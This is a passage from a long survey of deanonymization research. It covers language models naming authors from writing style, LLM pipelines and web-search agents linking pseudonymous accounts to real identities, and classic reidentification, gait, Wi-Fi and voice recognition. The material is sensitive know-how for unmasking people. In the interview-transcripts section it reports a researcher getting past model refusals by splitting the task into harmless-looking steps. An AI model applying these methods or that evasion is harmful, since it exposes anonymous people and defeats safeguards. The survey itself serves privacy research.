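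The rise from 53% to 76% is only eight papers, and style need not account for all of it. The full text also contains details of the method and the citations in the body, which the team left in, while the abstract already contains some of the authors' prose. The journal reviews allow a cleaner comparison because someone else chose the subject. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself. Each field has many experts, so knowing the field does little to identify the reviewer, and most of the information is in the review. That information could equally be how the reviewer writes or what they object to.

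The models' explanations include both style and content. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* described himself as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", and Fable 5.2 combined that phrase with his specialist view of a debate about income and happiness, his British spelling and his slightly foreign syntax. For a short story by Joyce Carol Oates, it listed clipped sentences without subjects and the theme. When the team sorted the explanations for 5,000 ICML reviews by topic, answers that cited technical reasoning or earlier research were right more often, and those that commented on the review's layout were right less often.

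A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it identified an author. Piper found some of Claude's reasons absurd, including a claim that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed. She suspects that the models recognize habits of style and make up the reasoning afterwards. The Maryland-led team used Argon with web search to check factual claims in the explanations of four models, including Argon, and found support for 96% of the claims it could assess. But a claim about a reviewer can be true without being the reason the model named that person.

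### Famous writers and everyone else

In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, a sceptical reply to Piper, the blogger Justis Mills argues that she is the best-known writer in a particular style, so a model that matches a text to the nearest prominent writer will often be right about her and wrong about her friends. Mills has blogged under his own name for years, but Claude could not name him from the full text of a recent post, even though he had accidentally included the blog's title. A reader with hundreds of pages of technical writing online reported that Opus 4.7 also could not identify them from their travel writing, even when told that the author was an academic in a certain field. Mills accepts that models will improve, but he sees no way to know whether they will be able to identify ordinary people in a month or in a decade.

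Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, tested the claim on himself. He announced that he had anonymously published a document about Ethereum sometime this decade, and challenged the public to find it. He estimated that between 200 and 2,000 other Ethereum documents were at least as important, and said he had no idea how hard the search would be. Someone found it with the help of AI. Buterin then explained that he had written the text in Chinese in 2024, had a language model on his own computer translate it into English, and corrected the translation by hand. By his account, the winner's AI had picked up on his habits of thought and his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms, which disguising the prose had not hidden.

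The searchers had an easier task than Piper's, since they knew the author and only had to find the document. Anyone could enter, and Buterin could confirm the answer, so the outcome gives no error rate. He is also one of the most widely read writers in his field, so the result does not refute Mills's argument. The Reddit results test it better, because few Reddit users are famous. The table groups comments by how often the account had posted in the same forum (a "subreddit") over a year, and gives the percentage that each model attributed to the right username.

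| Posts and comments in the year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33 | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54 | 29 | 19 | 9 |
| Over 500 | 165 | 69 | 36 | 19 | 13 |

Mills was right that a person whose writing barely appears in the models' training data is safe from this method for now, but people don't have to be famous to be identified. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a third of the comments by Reddit users who posted 51 to 200 times a year, or about one to four times a week. Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did about half as well on Reddit overall. Accuracy on fiction also rose with the writer's prominence. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 4% of the stories by people with no profile on the book site Goodreads, 18% of those by writers whose books had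 fewer than 100 ratings there, and all of those by writers with more than 10,000.

Several features of the Reddit test make it easier than unmasking a random user. The team used 32 subreddits that Claude had suggested as likely to have long recent comments. Results varied widely, with 79% for a forum about the programming language C++ and 13% for one about anthropology. The team suspects that AI companies favour programming forums when they choose training text. Heavy posters also contributed more of the comments, so the average per user is lower, at 24%. The accounts usually had a record in the subreddit each comment came from, so the model could draw on the same subjects and tone. Narayanan and colleagues found in 2012 that matching a person across two different blogs was much harder than matching posts from one blog, which is closer to the Reddit test. The ICML reviews are more like matching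 across blogs, since the models probably know most reviewers through their papers, and Fable 5.2 was right about them more than half the time.

Piper predicts that within a year or two a company will be able to paste an anonymous review from Glassdoor, a site where staff rate their employers, into an AI and learn who wrote it. The Maryland-led team's results don't yet support that prediction for an employee with no public writing. Identification is already plausible for an engineer who posts every week in a forum about their programming language, or for a researcher who has published many papers. Having another model paraphrase the text lowers the risk for such people but doesn't remove it.

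In the Reddit test, the right answer was a username, which is itself a pseudonym. If someone opens a second account to criticise their employer and a model recognises the writing, it links the new account to their older one. The searcher still has to work out who is behind the older account to get a legal name, but years of posts usually mention a job, a town or a former school.

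## Linking accounts through the details people disclose

Only one person may have a particular combination of job, town and former school, so these details can identify someone regardless of their writing style. Investigators have long used such facts to identify the people in anonymous records, but until recently this required either a lot of time or records with matching columns.

### Matching columns

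*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) showed that a few personal details can be enough to identify someone. For $20, Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. Many US states were giving researchers and companies hospital records that omitted names but often included the patient's postcode, birth date and sex. Anyone who matched these three details across the two datasets could put a name to a diagnosis.

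Cambridge, Massachusetts, had only 54,805 voters, but birth date, sex and postcode could combine there in 365,000 ways, given five postcodes and a century of birth dates. From 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that these three facts were enough to single out 87% of Americans. The share was 53% with town in place of postcode, and 18% with county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation on the 2000 census and got 63% instead of 87%.

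A searcher who has singled someone out still needs a list that has both the facts and the name to name them. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports a later test by Sweeney's team of volunteers who had shared their DNA data without their names. About 579 had given all three facts. Using voter rolls and other public records, the team named 241 of them (42%), and the project that held the data confirmed 97% of the names.

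Sweeney's method depended on three particular columns, but the Netflix Prize attack showed that almost any columns will work if there are enough of them. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

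Their method starts with a few films the target has rated, along with the approximate ratings and dates. It scores every record by adding points for each film that fits. Rarely rated films count for more, because a film's weight is 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it). A match on a film with 100 ratings adds 2.5 times as many points as a match on one with 100,000. The method then compares the two highest-scoring records and identifies a match only if the gap between them is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores.

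Two ratings, with dates accurate to within three days, singled out 68% of subscribers. Eight ratings singled out 99%, even when two of the eight were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. A few ratings are enough because each one rules out most other subscribers. If each known rating ruled out nine in ten of the remaining records, about 48,000 of the 480,189 records would be left after one rating, 480 after three, and fewer than one after six. A pool ten times larger would require only one more rating.

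To try this on real people, Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and looked for their Netflix records. They found two matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than 2. One man's private ratings included strong opinions on political documentaries and on films about Jesus. Two matches are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that linking accounts can expose things a person never posted publicly.

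Language models can now run this attack without a formula designed for it. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave two models plain-language instructions and pools of 1,000 Netflix records. Given only two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the original method. Claude 4.5 found it 53% of the time, and its results varied widely between samples.

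Both attacks still relied on tables with matching columns. A forum post has no birth date column, so someone had to read it to learn, for example, that its author had just turned forty.

### From posts to a name in four stages

Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline that uses language models to do that reading. In their main test, they started with a person's profile on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, and tried to find that person's account on Hacker News, a technology forum. They found 987 people whose Hacker News accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and searched for each person among about 89,000 active accounts.

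**Extract.** This step turns everything a user has posted into a short profile. In the team's Reddit tests, a cheap model first discarded comments that revealed nothing about their author, and a stronger one condensed the rest into a list of lasting details. One invented example in the paper is a paediatric nurse in a Canadian town who keeps pythons and brews mead.

**Search.** Software turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that here represents the profile's content rather than its owner's writing style. It then returns the 100 accounts whose embeddings are closest to the target's. Comparing embeddings takes little enough computation to cover all 89,000 accounts.

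In the **Reason** step, a language model reads the 100 profiles and picks the most likely match, or none. If it picks one, a more expensive model examines the pair in detail.

**Calibrate.** Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the searcher discards those below a chosen threshold.

The table gives recall at two levels of precision. In the Reddit test, the team split the comment histories of 5,000 users into an earlier and a later half, at least a year apart, and looked for each user's later half among 10,000 candidates. The first row is for an adaptation of the Netflix method that uses attributes such as employers and programming languages for Hacker News, and the forums a person posts in for Reddit.

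| Method | Hacker News, 90% precision | Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit, 90% precision | Reddit, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With reasoning and a tournament | not tested | not tested | 67.3% | 38.4% |

At 99% precision on Hacker News, adding the reasoning stage to search raises recall from 4.4% to 45.1%. The system then names about 445 people correctly instead of about 43, and four or five wrongly. Elsewhere in the paper, Lermen and colleagues give 33.0% instead of 45.1% for what appears to be the same measurement, so the exact gain is uncertain, but either figure is more than seven times the recall of search alone.

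Reasoning matters this much because embeddings can narrow the search to a shortlist but are bad at picking the right person from it. On Reddit, the closest embedding belonged to the right person about 60% of the time, and the right person was among the 15 closest about 80% of the time. Similarity was also a poor guide to whether a match was real. When the team ranked 10,000 searches by similarity, half of them for people who were not in the pool, the ranking separated the two groups barely better than chance. Two strangers who both write Python in Seattle will have similar profiles, but a language model can consider how unusual each shared detail is. In the paper's example, two film reviewers match because both single out the same actor, the same rooftop scene and its neon lighting.

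The tournament in the last row is another way to calibrate. A small model compares two proposed matches and picks the more plausible one. Over 15 rounds, each match earns a rating from its wins and losses, as chess players do. This nearly doubled recall at 99% precision on Reddit, but it needs a large batch of targets, so it doesn't help someone looking for a single person. On a film discussion task, it did worse than the stronger model's own confidence scores.

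That film task shows how much linking accounts depends on the amount a person discloses. The team selected 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both the main film forum and smaller ones, and treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts. The software could use only the films mentioned, with approximate ratings and dates.

| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
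|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Overall recall at 90% precision was 8.5%. Most people were not matched because their accounts mentioned only a few of the same films. The team had already excluded anyone whose accounts had no film in common.

### Larger pools and longer odds

Hacker News has far fewer users than Reddit or X, so the effect of pool size matters. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision was 82% with 100 candidates and 63% with 10,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for pools of up to 89,000:

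recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers recall by about nine percentage points. If that trend held, recall would be 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. Without the reasoning stage, it would fall to 12% at a million and to zero at ten million. Extrapolating the Reddit results in a similar way gives about 35% at a million.

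The million-candidate estimates are plausible, but the 100-million one is for a pool over a thousand times larger than any tested. Performance is also likely to fall faster than the trend line predicts, because the search stage passes on only 100 profiles and the reasoning stage cannot identify anyone the search missed. A bigger pool has more similar profiles that can take those 100 places.

All these figures assume that the person has an account in the pool. The team's 5,000 Reddit searches with no correct match are too few to support its estimate of 9% recall when only one search in 10,000 has a match, but they are more informative when matches are more common. With no false positives in 5,000 searches, the usual 95% upper bound on the true false-positive rate is 0.06%. At that rate and 9% recall, precision would be about 89% if one search in 20 had a match, but only 60% if one in 100 did.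 The evidence therefore supports confident naming when a fair share of the people sought are in the pool, but gives little information about searches where almost nobody is.

### An agent with web search

The four-stage pipeline needs a prepared pool of candidates. Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent (a language model that can run web searches and decide what to look up next) that starts with only a summary of an account. They ran it on 338 Hacker News users whose LinkedIn pages were known. They removed names, handles and personal websites from the summaries but left in employers, universities, home towns and the names of colleagues.

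The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. It cost $1 to $4 per profile, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. It did less well on two smaller groups from Reddit. It correctly named 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong names, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for comments on their CVs in a software careers forum, with one wrong name. The team thinks the careers group was harder because many of its members discussed only general software topics.

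Search histories can also be enough to identify someone. From logs that AOL released in 2006, Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. Their web-searching agent named ten people whose identities the team could confirm from public records. Because the team picked histories that looked promising, ten in 40 overstates the risk to a typical AOL user.

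### The interview transcripts

In the tests above, the researchers anonymized the accounts themselves. The main exception is a set of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 after removing some identifying details. In them, an AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 scientists who had mentioned a published work and used an agent to search for it. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The agent was very confident about seven matches, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. Some of the works were theses, which identify the scientist because they have one author, while a paper with five authors only narrows the search to five people. Li avoided refusals by splitting the task into steps that each looked harmless.

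Li reported the problem to Anthropic a day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description and, as of early January 2026, had done nothing further.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists without splitting up the task. It named 11, and the team rejected two because details in the transcripts contradicted the match. The remaining nine are 27% of those tested and 7% of all 125 scientists. The agent gave no name for the other 22, in some cases because the model refused, so it may be able to identify more people than it did here. The nine matches are unconfirmed, however. Lermen and colleagues stress that they relied on their own checking because no list of the participants' real names is public.

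Two later studies extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) found 53 with verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) counted only interviews for which the same name came up in at least three of four separate runs, which left 43 (3.4%). Repetition removes lucky guesses, but a wrong name that fits the transcript well could come up every time.

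Wen and Li built 822 artificial interviews so that they would know whom each one was based on. They chose real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to a web page. A language model wrote an interview for each person using facts from that page, and the team removed the direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The five best of 15 set-ups identified 47–48% of the people, and two of those five used models whose weights anyone can download. When the six strongest set-ups rated a name as high-confidence, it was correct 89–97% of the time.

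Most failures happened because no page naming the right person turned up in the agent's search results. When one did, the agent gave the right answer 91% of the time, but even the best set-up got that far for only 53% of the interviews. With web search switched off, three models still named 15–28% of the people from what they had learned in training. Professors, whose work is indexed online, were the easiest to identify. On average, a set-up confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors.

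Wen and Li used stricter checks and a weaker model on the real interviews, which partly explains the gap between 48% on the artificial interviews and 3.4% on the real ones. Much of the gap is probably because everyone in the artificial set had a public web page about themselves, while many of the workers Anthropic interviewed presumably did not.

### Would it work on someone who is hiding?

The same difference affects the Hacker News results. People who link their account to their LinkedIn page have no reason to be careful about what else they post, and removing the link afterwards doesn't remove the employers and home towns they mentioned. The Reddit tests avoid this problem, but they split a single account in two, so both halves come from someone using one name. A person with a separate account for criticising their employer would probably avoid the subjects they discuss under their main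 one.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for these reasons. They argue that their rate of wrong guesses should still hold elsewhere, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average user than about the people in their tests. That is reasonable for an attacker who declines to answer when the evidence is thin. But their agent named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 20% of the Reddit academics and 3% of the careers group. The two Reddit groups are small, but the spread suggests that the rate of wrong guesses depends on whom the agent is looking for.

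Precision falls when fewer people can be found, even if the rate of wrong guesses stays the same. If the agent correctly identified only a tenth as many among 338 more careful people and still made 25 mistakes, its precision would be 48% instead of 90%.

The models might also have memorised the accounts during training. Lermen and colleagues reply that more reasoning improved the results, which memory alone would not explain. That argument is weaker now, because the Maryland-led team found in December 2026 that extra reasoning also helps a model name little-known Reddit users from memory. Whether the model used reasoning or memory makes no difference to the person behind the account, but it matters for predicting results on a platform whose posts the models have never seen, where recall could be lower.

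But newer models may identify more people. The strongest model in the pipeline was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and several generations have followed it. In Wen and Li's test on 143 artificial interviews that at least one set-up had solved, a small model from April 2025 identified 42% of the people and a model from July 2026 identified 95%, both with web search.

### Adding writing style

Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on what people said, and suggested combining this with stylometry. Zhang and Zhang tried combining content and style to identify the reporters behind news articles, which reveal little about the reporter's life. Their agent first extracts the topic, date and likely publisher, and uses these to list possible reporters. It then compares the article with each reporter's earlier work. Software measures features such as average sentence length, punctuation and the share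 of words that appear only once, and a language model uses these figures to judge whether the same person wrote both. Without the figures, the model tended to conclude that any two articles differed greatly in style, even when both were plain news prose.

In one test the agent had to say whether a particular reporter had written each article, and half were by that reporter. With 500 earlier articles to compare, it scored an F1 of 0.83, against 0.68 for the same model without the style measurements. With only ten earlier articles it scored 0.67, no better than always answering "yes". The gains levelled off at about 300 articles. F1 fell to 0.60 with three suspects and to 0.36 with ten.

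The agent did much worse without a list of suspects. Using the database of journalists, it ranked the right reporter first for 7.8% of articles and in the top three for 15.6%, compared with 4.2% and 9.2% without the style measurements. When it had to find the candidates through web search, it never succeeded. Even when the right reporter was on the list, it ranked them first only 12.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick from 20 names.

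Style measurements therefore roughly doubled a low success rate. The 67% rate on Hacker News was higher mostly because those users had often written about their jobs and lives for years, while a news article reveals little beyond its subject and publisher. Zhang and Zhang also used an older model, GPT-4.1, and tested only English-language news, where editors and house style make reporters sound alike. Style measurements might help more with unedited forum posts.

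## Identifying people by gait

Gait recognition compares how a person walks, and usually the shape of their body, with recordings of known people. It is mainly of interest where a camera can't get a usable picture of the face. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 volunteers outdoors from up to 100 metres away, in conditions meant to resemble a border crossing. Without a zoom lens, the average face at 100 metres was 18 by 22 pixels, with about four pixels between the eyes. On footage from a third-floor camera, the four face recognition models they tested had equal error rates of 37–44%, compared with 50% for guessing. At 100 metres, the outline of a walking body is still visible, and the walker doesn't have to face the camera.

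### From video to match

A gait system first has to find the walker in each frame and follow them through the video. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system called FarSight does this. Its main detector sometimes mistakes objects such as traffic cones for people, so FarSight also runs a second detector and keeps only the bodies that both find. When people cross in front of each other, tracking software can also confuse their identities and mix one person's steps with another's. FarSight therefore stores a summary of each person's appearance and compares it with whoever reappears.

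Software then removes most of the picture. A segmentation program can turn each frame into a white silhouette on a black background, or a pose program can reduce it to the positions of the joints. A neural network then computes an embedding from the whole sequence. *Combo-Gait* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses silhouettes of only 64 by 44 pixels and training clips of 30 frames. At ordinary video speed, a clip lasts about one second, roughly the time it takes to walk a full cycle of two steps. The network merges the frames and produces 256 numbers for each of 16 parts of the body.

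The training resembles the contrastive learning used for writing style. A common rule, the triplet loss, takes one clip, a second clip of the same person and a clip of somebody else:

loss = max(0, d₊ − d₋ + m)

Here d₊ is the distance between the embeddings of the two clips of the same person, d₋ is the distance to the stranger's clip, and m is a fixed margin. If d₊ is 0.6, d₋ is 0.7 and m is 0.2, the loss is 0.1, and it is zero only when the stranger's clip is at least 0.2 further away than the same person's. To identify a new walker, the system compares their embedding with the reference data, called the gallery, and ranks the people in it by similarity.

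### Silhouettes, skeletons and colour video

Silhouettes need little computation and survive poor image quality, but a long coat or a different camera angle changes the outline. Skeletons should suffer less from clothing, but they depend on software finding the joints correctly and discard most of the body's shape. Early skeleton systems did badly outside easy tests. *MHRGait* (2026) reports that GaitGraph2, a 2022 model, had a rank-1 accuracy of 80.3% for normal walking in a laboratory and 5.6% on a dataset where people changed clothes or carried bags. MHRGait, which works from a detailed model of the body's pose, scored 97.2% and 68.2% on the same two tests.

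Combo-Gait uses both silhouettes and a three-dimensional body model, which describes each frame with 82 numbers: 69 for the pose, 10 for the body's shape and 3 for the direction it faces. On the long-range videos described below, Combo-Gait's rank-1 accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 59.0% for the best of eight earlier systems. The ten shape numbers describe a person's build, not their movement, so a "gait" match is partly a match of body proportions.

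The newest approach starts from colour video and a large general-purpose image model. FarSight's gait component, BigGait, is one example. It resizes each picture of the walker to 448 by 224 pixels and gives it to the image model DINOv2, which divides it into a grid of 32 by 16 patches and computes a row of numbers for each patch. BigGait collects these numbers from four depths of the network and processes them in three steps.

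First, a small network separates the body from the background and blanks out the background. Another extracts the body's shape. A third tries to remove the texture of clothing, such as stripes and logos, and leave something closer to a skeleton. During training, a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring patches discourages it from keeping texture. A network could satisfy that penalty by giving the same output everywhere, so a second penalty encourages it to use all its C output channels:

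penalty = log C + Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is channel i's share of the total activity. With 16 channels, the penalty is 2.77 if one channel has all the activity and zero if all 16 have equal shares. BigGait then merges the shape and skeleton-like features and passes them to a conventional gait network, which computes the embedding.

Colour video holds much more information than an outline, including hair, shoes and faces, which a network could use to identify people instead of their gait. The clothing penalty reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The gain from colour is still large. In the comparison in *MHRGait*, Gait-X, which takes colour video alongside another input, averaged 88.6% on the clothing dataset and 82.0% when people had changed all their clothes.

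### From the laboratory to the street

The standard laboratory test is CASIA-B, which has 124 people filmed from 11 angles as they walk normally, carry a bag or wear different clothes. Tests closer to everyday conditions are much larger and less controlled. According to *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026), Gait3D was filmed by 39 cameras in a supermarket and has 1,000 people in its test set, while GREW has 26,345 people filmed by 882 cameras. CCPG, the clothing dataset above, has 200 people and more than 16,000 clips.

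*Occluded Gait Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives results for the same models in both settings. The table shows rank-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Laboratory, normal walk | Laboratory, bag | Laboratory, changed clothes | Gait3D | GREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaitSet (2019) | 92.4 | 83.0 | 65.2 | 36.7 | 46.3 |
| GaitGL (2021) | 94.5 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 29.7 | 47.3 |
| GaitBase (2023) | 94.4 | 88.5 | 68.7 | 64.6 | 60.1 |

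GaitGL beat GaitSet in every laboratory condition but did worse in the supermarket, so laboratory scores were a poor guide to which system would work better elsewhere. Accuracy is lower in the supermarket partly because there are more candidates. The usual laboratory test searches among only 50 of CASIA-B's 124 people, and a group of 1,000 includes more lookalikes. The videos are also worse, because shelves and other shoppers hide parts of the body, and people turn, stop and appear at unplanned angles. In laboratory tests, the most damaging kind of occlusion alone lowered GaitBase's average accuracy over the three conditions from 83.9% to 74.4%.

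Newer systems have closed much of the gap. In January 2026, *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* reported 76.7% on Gait3D and 81.0% on GREW for its RRS-Gait model. Three months later, *BarbieGait* reported 76.5% and 80.2% with a different design. These are among the highest published figures for the two datasets, and they are a fair guide to what to expect from a search among people filmed by many ordinary cameras, if everyone sought is in the gallery.

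Results on Gait3D and GREW are less informative about finding someone on another day because, as *BarbieGait* points out, people in those datasets rarely change clothes between clips. A person sought next week will probably be wearing something else, and gait systems have most trouble when clothing changes. On a set of 1,050 people that includes night-time clips, umbrellas and uniforms, *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) beat a leading earlier system by 4.6 points overall, but its rank-1 accuracy was 64.8% when clothing changed.

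*Human Identification at a Distance* (2026) reports a higher score, 94.2%, for the best entry in a 2025 competition. Scores from different datasets can't be ranked against each other, though, because the people, cameras and galleries differ.

### Long distances and drones

The most demanding published tests come from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It aims to recognise people from more than 300 metres away, through turbulent air, or from watchtowers and drones that look down at more than 20 degrees, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). Its test videos include distances of up to 1,000 metres, drones at up to 400 metres and angles of up to 50 degrees. BRIAR began with seven full teams and two partial ones, and two teams reached the third phase. Michigan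 State University, which leads the FarSight team, received $12 million. Liu (2025), who works on FarSight, calls BRIAR one of the largest biometrics projects in the United States.

FarSight merges face, body shape and gait, but Liu and colleagues also tested each signal separately. They used 1,619 video tracks of 424 people, most filmed from far away or from above. Each search covered a gallery of about 880 people, about 670 of whom never appeared in the test videos. The table compares the results for gait and face recognition, in per cent.

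| Measure | Gait, face visible | Face, face visible | Gait, face unusable | Face, face unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs accepted, at a false match rate of 0.1% | 66.3 | 66.4 | 61.2 | 30.7 |
| Right person among the top 20 | 93.2 | 80.0 | 90.6 | 42.9 |
| Right person named, when 1% of searches for absent people return a name | 24.1 | 42.9 | 21.7 | 17.5 |

The earlier version of the gait component accepted only 18.9% of true pairs in the first test, and Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to BigGait. The high score in the second row comes from a more lenient test, which lets the system return 20 names out of about 880 and never requires it to report that the person is absent. In the third row, where the system has to reject strangers, the same gait component misses about three-quarters of the people in the gallery. Training on simulated searches for absent people helped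 only slightly, cutting the share of people missed from 79.7% to 77.4% in an ablation on an older version of the test.

If a camera with this performance filmed 10,000 passers-by, five of whom were in the gallery, it would on average correctly identify one of the five and wrongly match about 100 strangers to people in the gallery. The gait component could still help an analyst who already suspects that a particular person was there, because that requires one comparison instead of a search.

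The news report *AI security cameras may soon recognize your walk* (Vargas, July 2026) suggested that cameras might soon recognise people's walks before their faces. The BRIAR figures support this when the face is unusable. When the face is visible, gait recognition does as well as face recognition at comparing two samples but finds far fewer people in an open-set search.

Accuracy falls with distance, but less than might be expected. Wang and colleagues trained Combo-Gait on 522 BRIAR volunteers and tested it on 244 others. Its rank-1 accuracy was 75% at close range, between 61% and 65% from 100 to 500 metres, 55% at 600 metres and 48% at 1,000 metres. The last figure is shaky because the test appears to have had only 27 videos at that distance, of which the system matched 13 correctly. This is inferred from the percentages given for 1,000 metres, which are all multiples of 1/27.

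Combo-Gait also estimates personal traits. It got a walker's sex right 91% of the time, the body mass group (one of four) 73% of the time and the 20-year age band 52% of the time. These estimates can help identify someone who isn't in any gallery, because an investigator can use sex and build to shorten a list of suspects.

### Identification by Wi-Fi

Walking also changes radio signals. Most modern Wi-Fi routers use several antennas to aim their transmissions at each device. To help the router aim, each phone or laptop measures how the signal arrives and sends back a compressed description, called beamforming feedback. Bodies reflect and absorb radio waves, so the feedback changes when someone walks between the router and a device. Devices send the feedback unencrypted, and *Wi-BFI* (2023) introduced a tool that reads it from the air without access to the devices. The person walking by doesn't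 need to carry a phone, because their movement changes the feedback from other people's devices.

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used this feedback to identify 197 people. *Ordinary Wi-Fi can identify people with nearly 100% accuracy* (Uko, 2026) reports the result, and the figure in its title is accurate for the test. The test was closed-set, so the software only had to decide which of the 197 people had produced a new recording. Random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time, so the signal clearly contains a lot of information about the person. But software built this way would also give a stranger one of the 197 names.

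The test also included only 19,306 pairs of different people, too few to show how rare false matches would be in a larger pool. Even if the software had never confused a pair, the usual 95% upper bound on the false match rate would be about 1 in 6,400. At that rate, a search in a city of 100,000 people would match about 16 strangers.

Identifying people this way would also be harder across a city. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) describes the feedback as carrying signatures specific to the environment and the device, so a system trained on a person's walk in one place may fail in another with different walls and routers. In a busy street, many bodies also disturb the signal at once. The Karlsruhe result applies best to a place like a small office, where the layout stays the same and the same few dozen people come and go.

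### What changes a walk

Clothing and bags are the best-measured sources of error because researchers can ask volunteers to change coats. Shoes also affect accuracy. The Royal Society's *Walk this way* summarises a study that identified more than 700 people from the forces their feet exerted on pressure pads. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 100%, depending on conditions such as footwear, walking speed and body mass. Models trained on people in their own shoes reached at least 89%. Camera angle and occlusion don't affect pressure pads, so the lowest scores show that the walk itself varies.

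IEEE's *Gait recognition* adds uneven ground and ageing to the list. Ageing gradually makes old recordings less useful, so people have to be recorded again. An injury can change someone's walk suddenly. None of the datasets above has a condition for injury, so nobody can tell from them how often a sprained ankle would hide someone or a permanent limp would make them easier to identify.

A change in camera angle can cause errors in gait recognition even when the walker is the same. To test this, Komaty and colleagues recorded volunteers in two sessions several weeks apart, moved the ground-level camera between sessions, and compared clips of each walking direction only with clips of the other directions. The reference gallery contained one normal walk per person, while the later clips included phone calls, bags and changed jackets.

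### The need for a named gallery

They used such a small gallery because they consider it unfeasible to collect good recordings of walks remotely. A traveller can register their face at home with a phone, but a useful recording of their gait needs a camera at a distance and room to walk. A border system would therefore have to use ordinary surveillance footage as its reference data, and somebody would have to attach names to it. The organisers of research datasets know which clips belong to the same person because they recorded or labelled them, whereas a city's cameras record thousands of unnamed walkers.

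A language model can use signed articles and long-lived accounts to associate a writing style with a name, but most people have never published a video of themselves walking. Gait recognition can still link two clips of the same unknown person, and so follow them from one camera to another, but it needs walking footage labeled with names to identify them.

An organisation that controls a door can easily build a named gallery. If a camera films the entrance and staff open it with personal badges, each entry pairs a name with a walk. New recordings keep the gallery current as people age and change coats. Suppose such an employer wanted to identify a masked member of staff in footage from its building, using a system that performed as FarSight's gait component did in the first row of the table. With 50 staff, about 93% of the people it flagged over many such searches would be the right person.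 With 500 staff, the share would be 57%. Indoor cameras are closer than the ones in BRIAR, so a real system might do better, but the employer would still need other evidence before treating a match as proof.

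## Identifying people by voice

Like gait recognition, speaker recognition needs recordings with names attached. Far more of these exist for voices than for gaits, because people are usually named when they speak on podcasts, at conferences or in radio interviews. If someone speaks anonymously on one podcast but once gave a talk under their own name, a public recording of that talk can serve as reference data.

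### From speech to a decision

Software first turns the sound into spectral frames. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) measured the energy in 80 frequency bands over 25-millisecond slices, with a new slice starting every 10 milliseconds, so one second of speech gives about 100 rows of 80 numbers. The rows depend on the words, but also on the speaker's pitch and the resonances of their throat and mouth.

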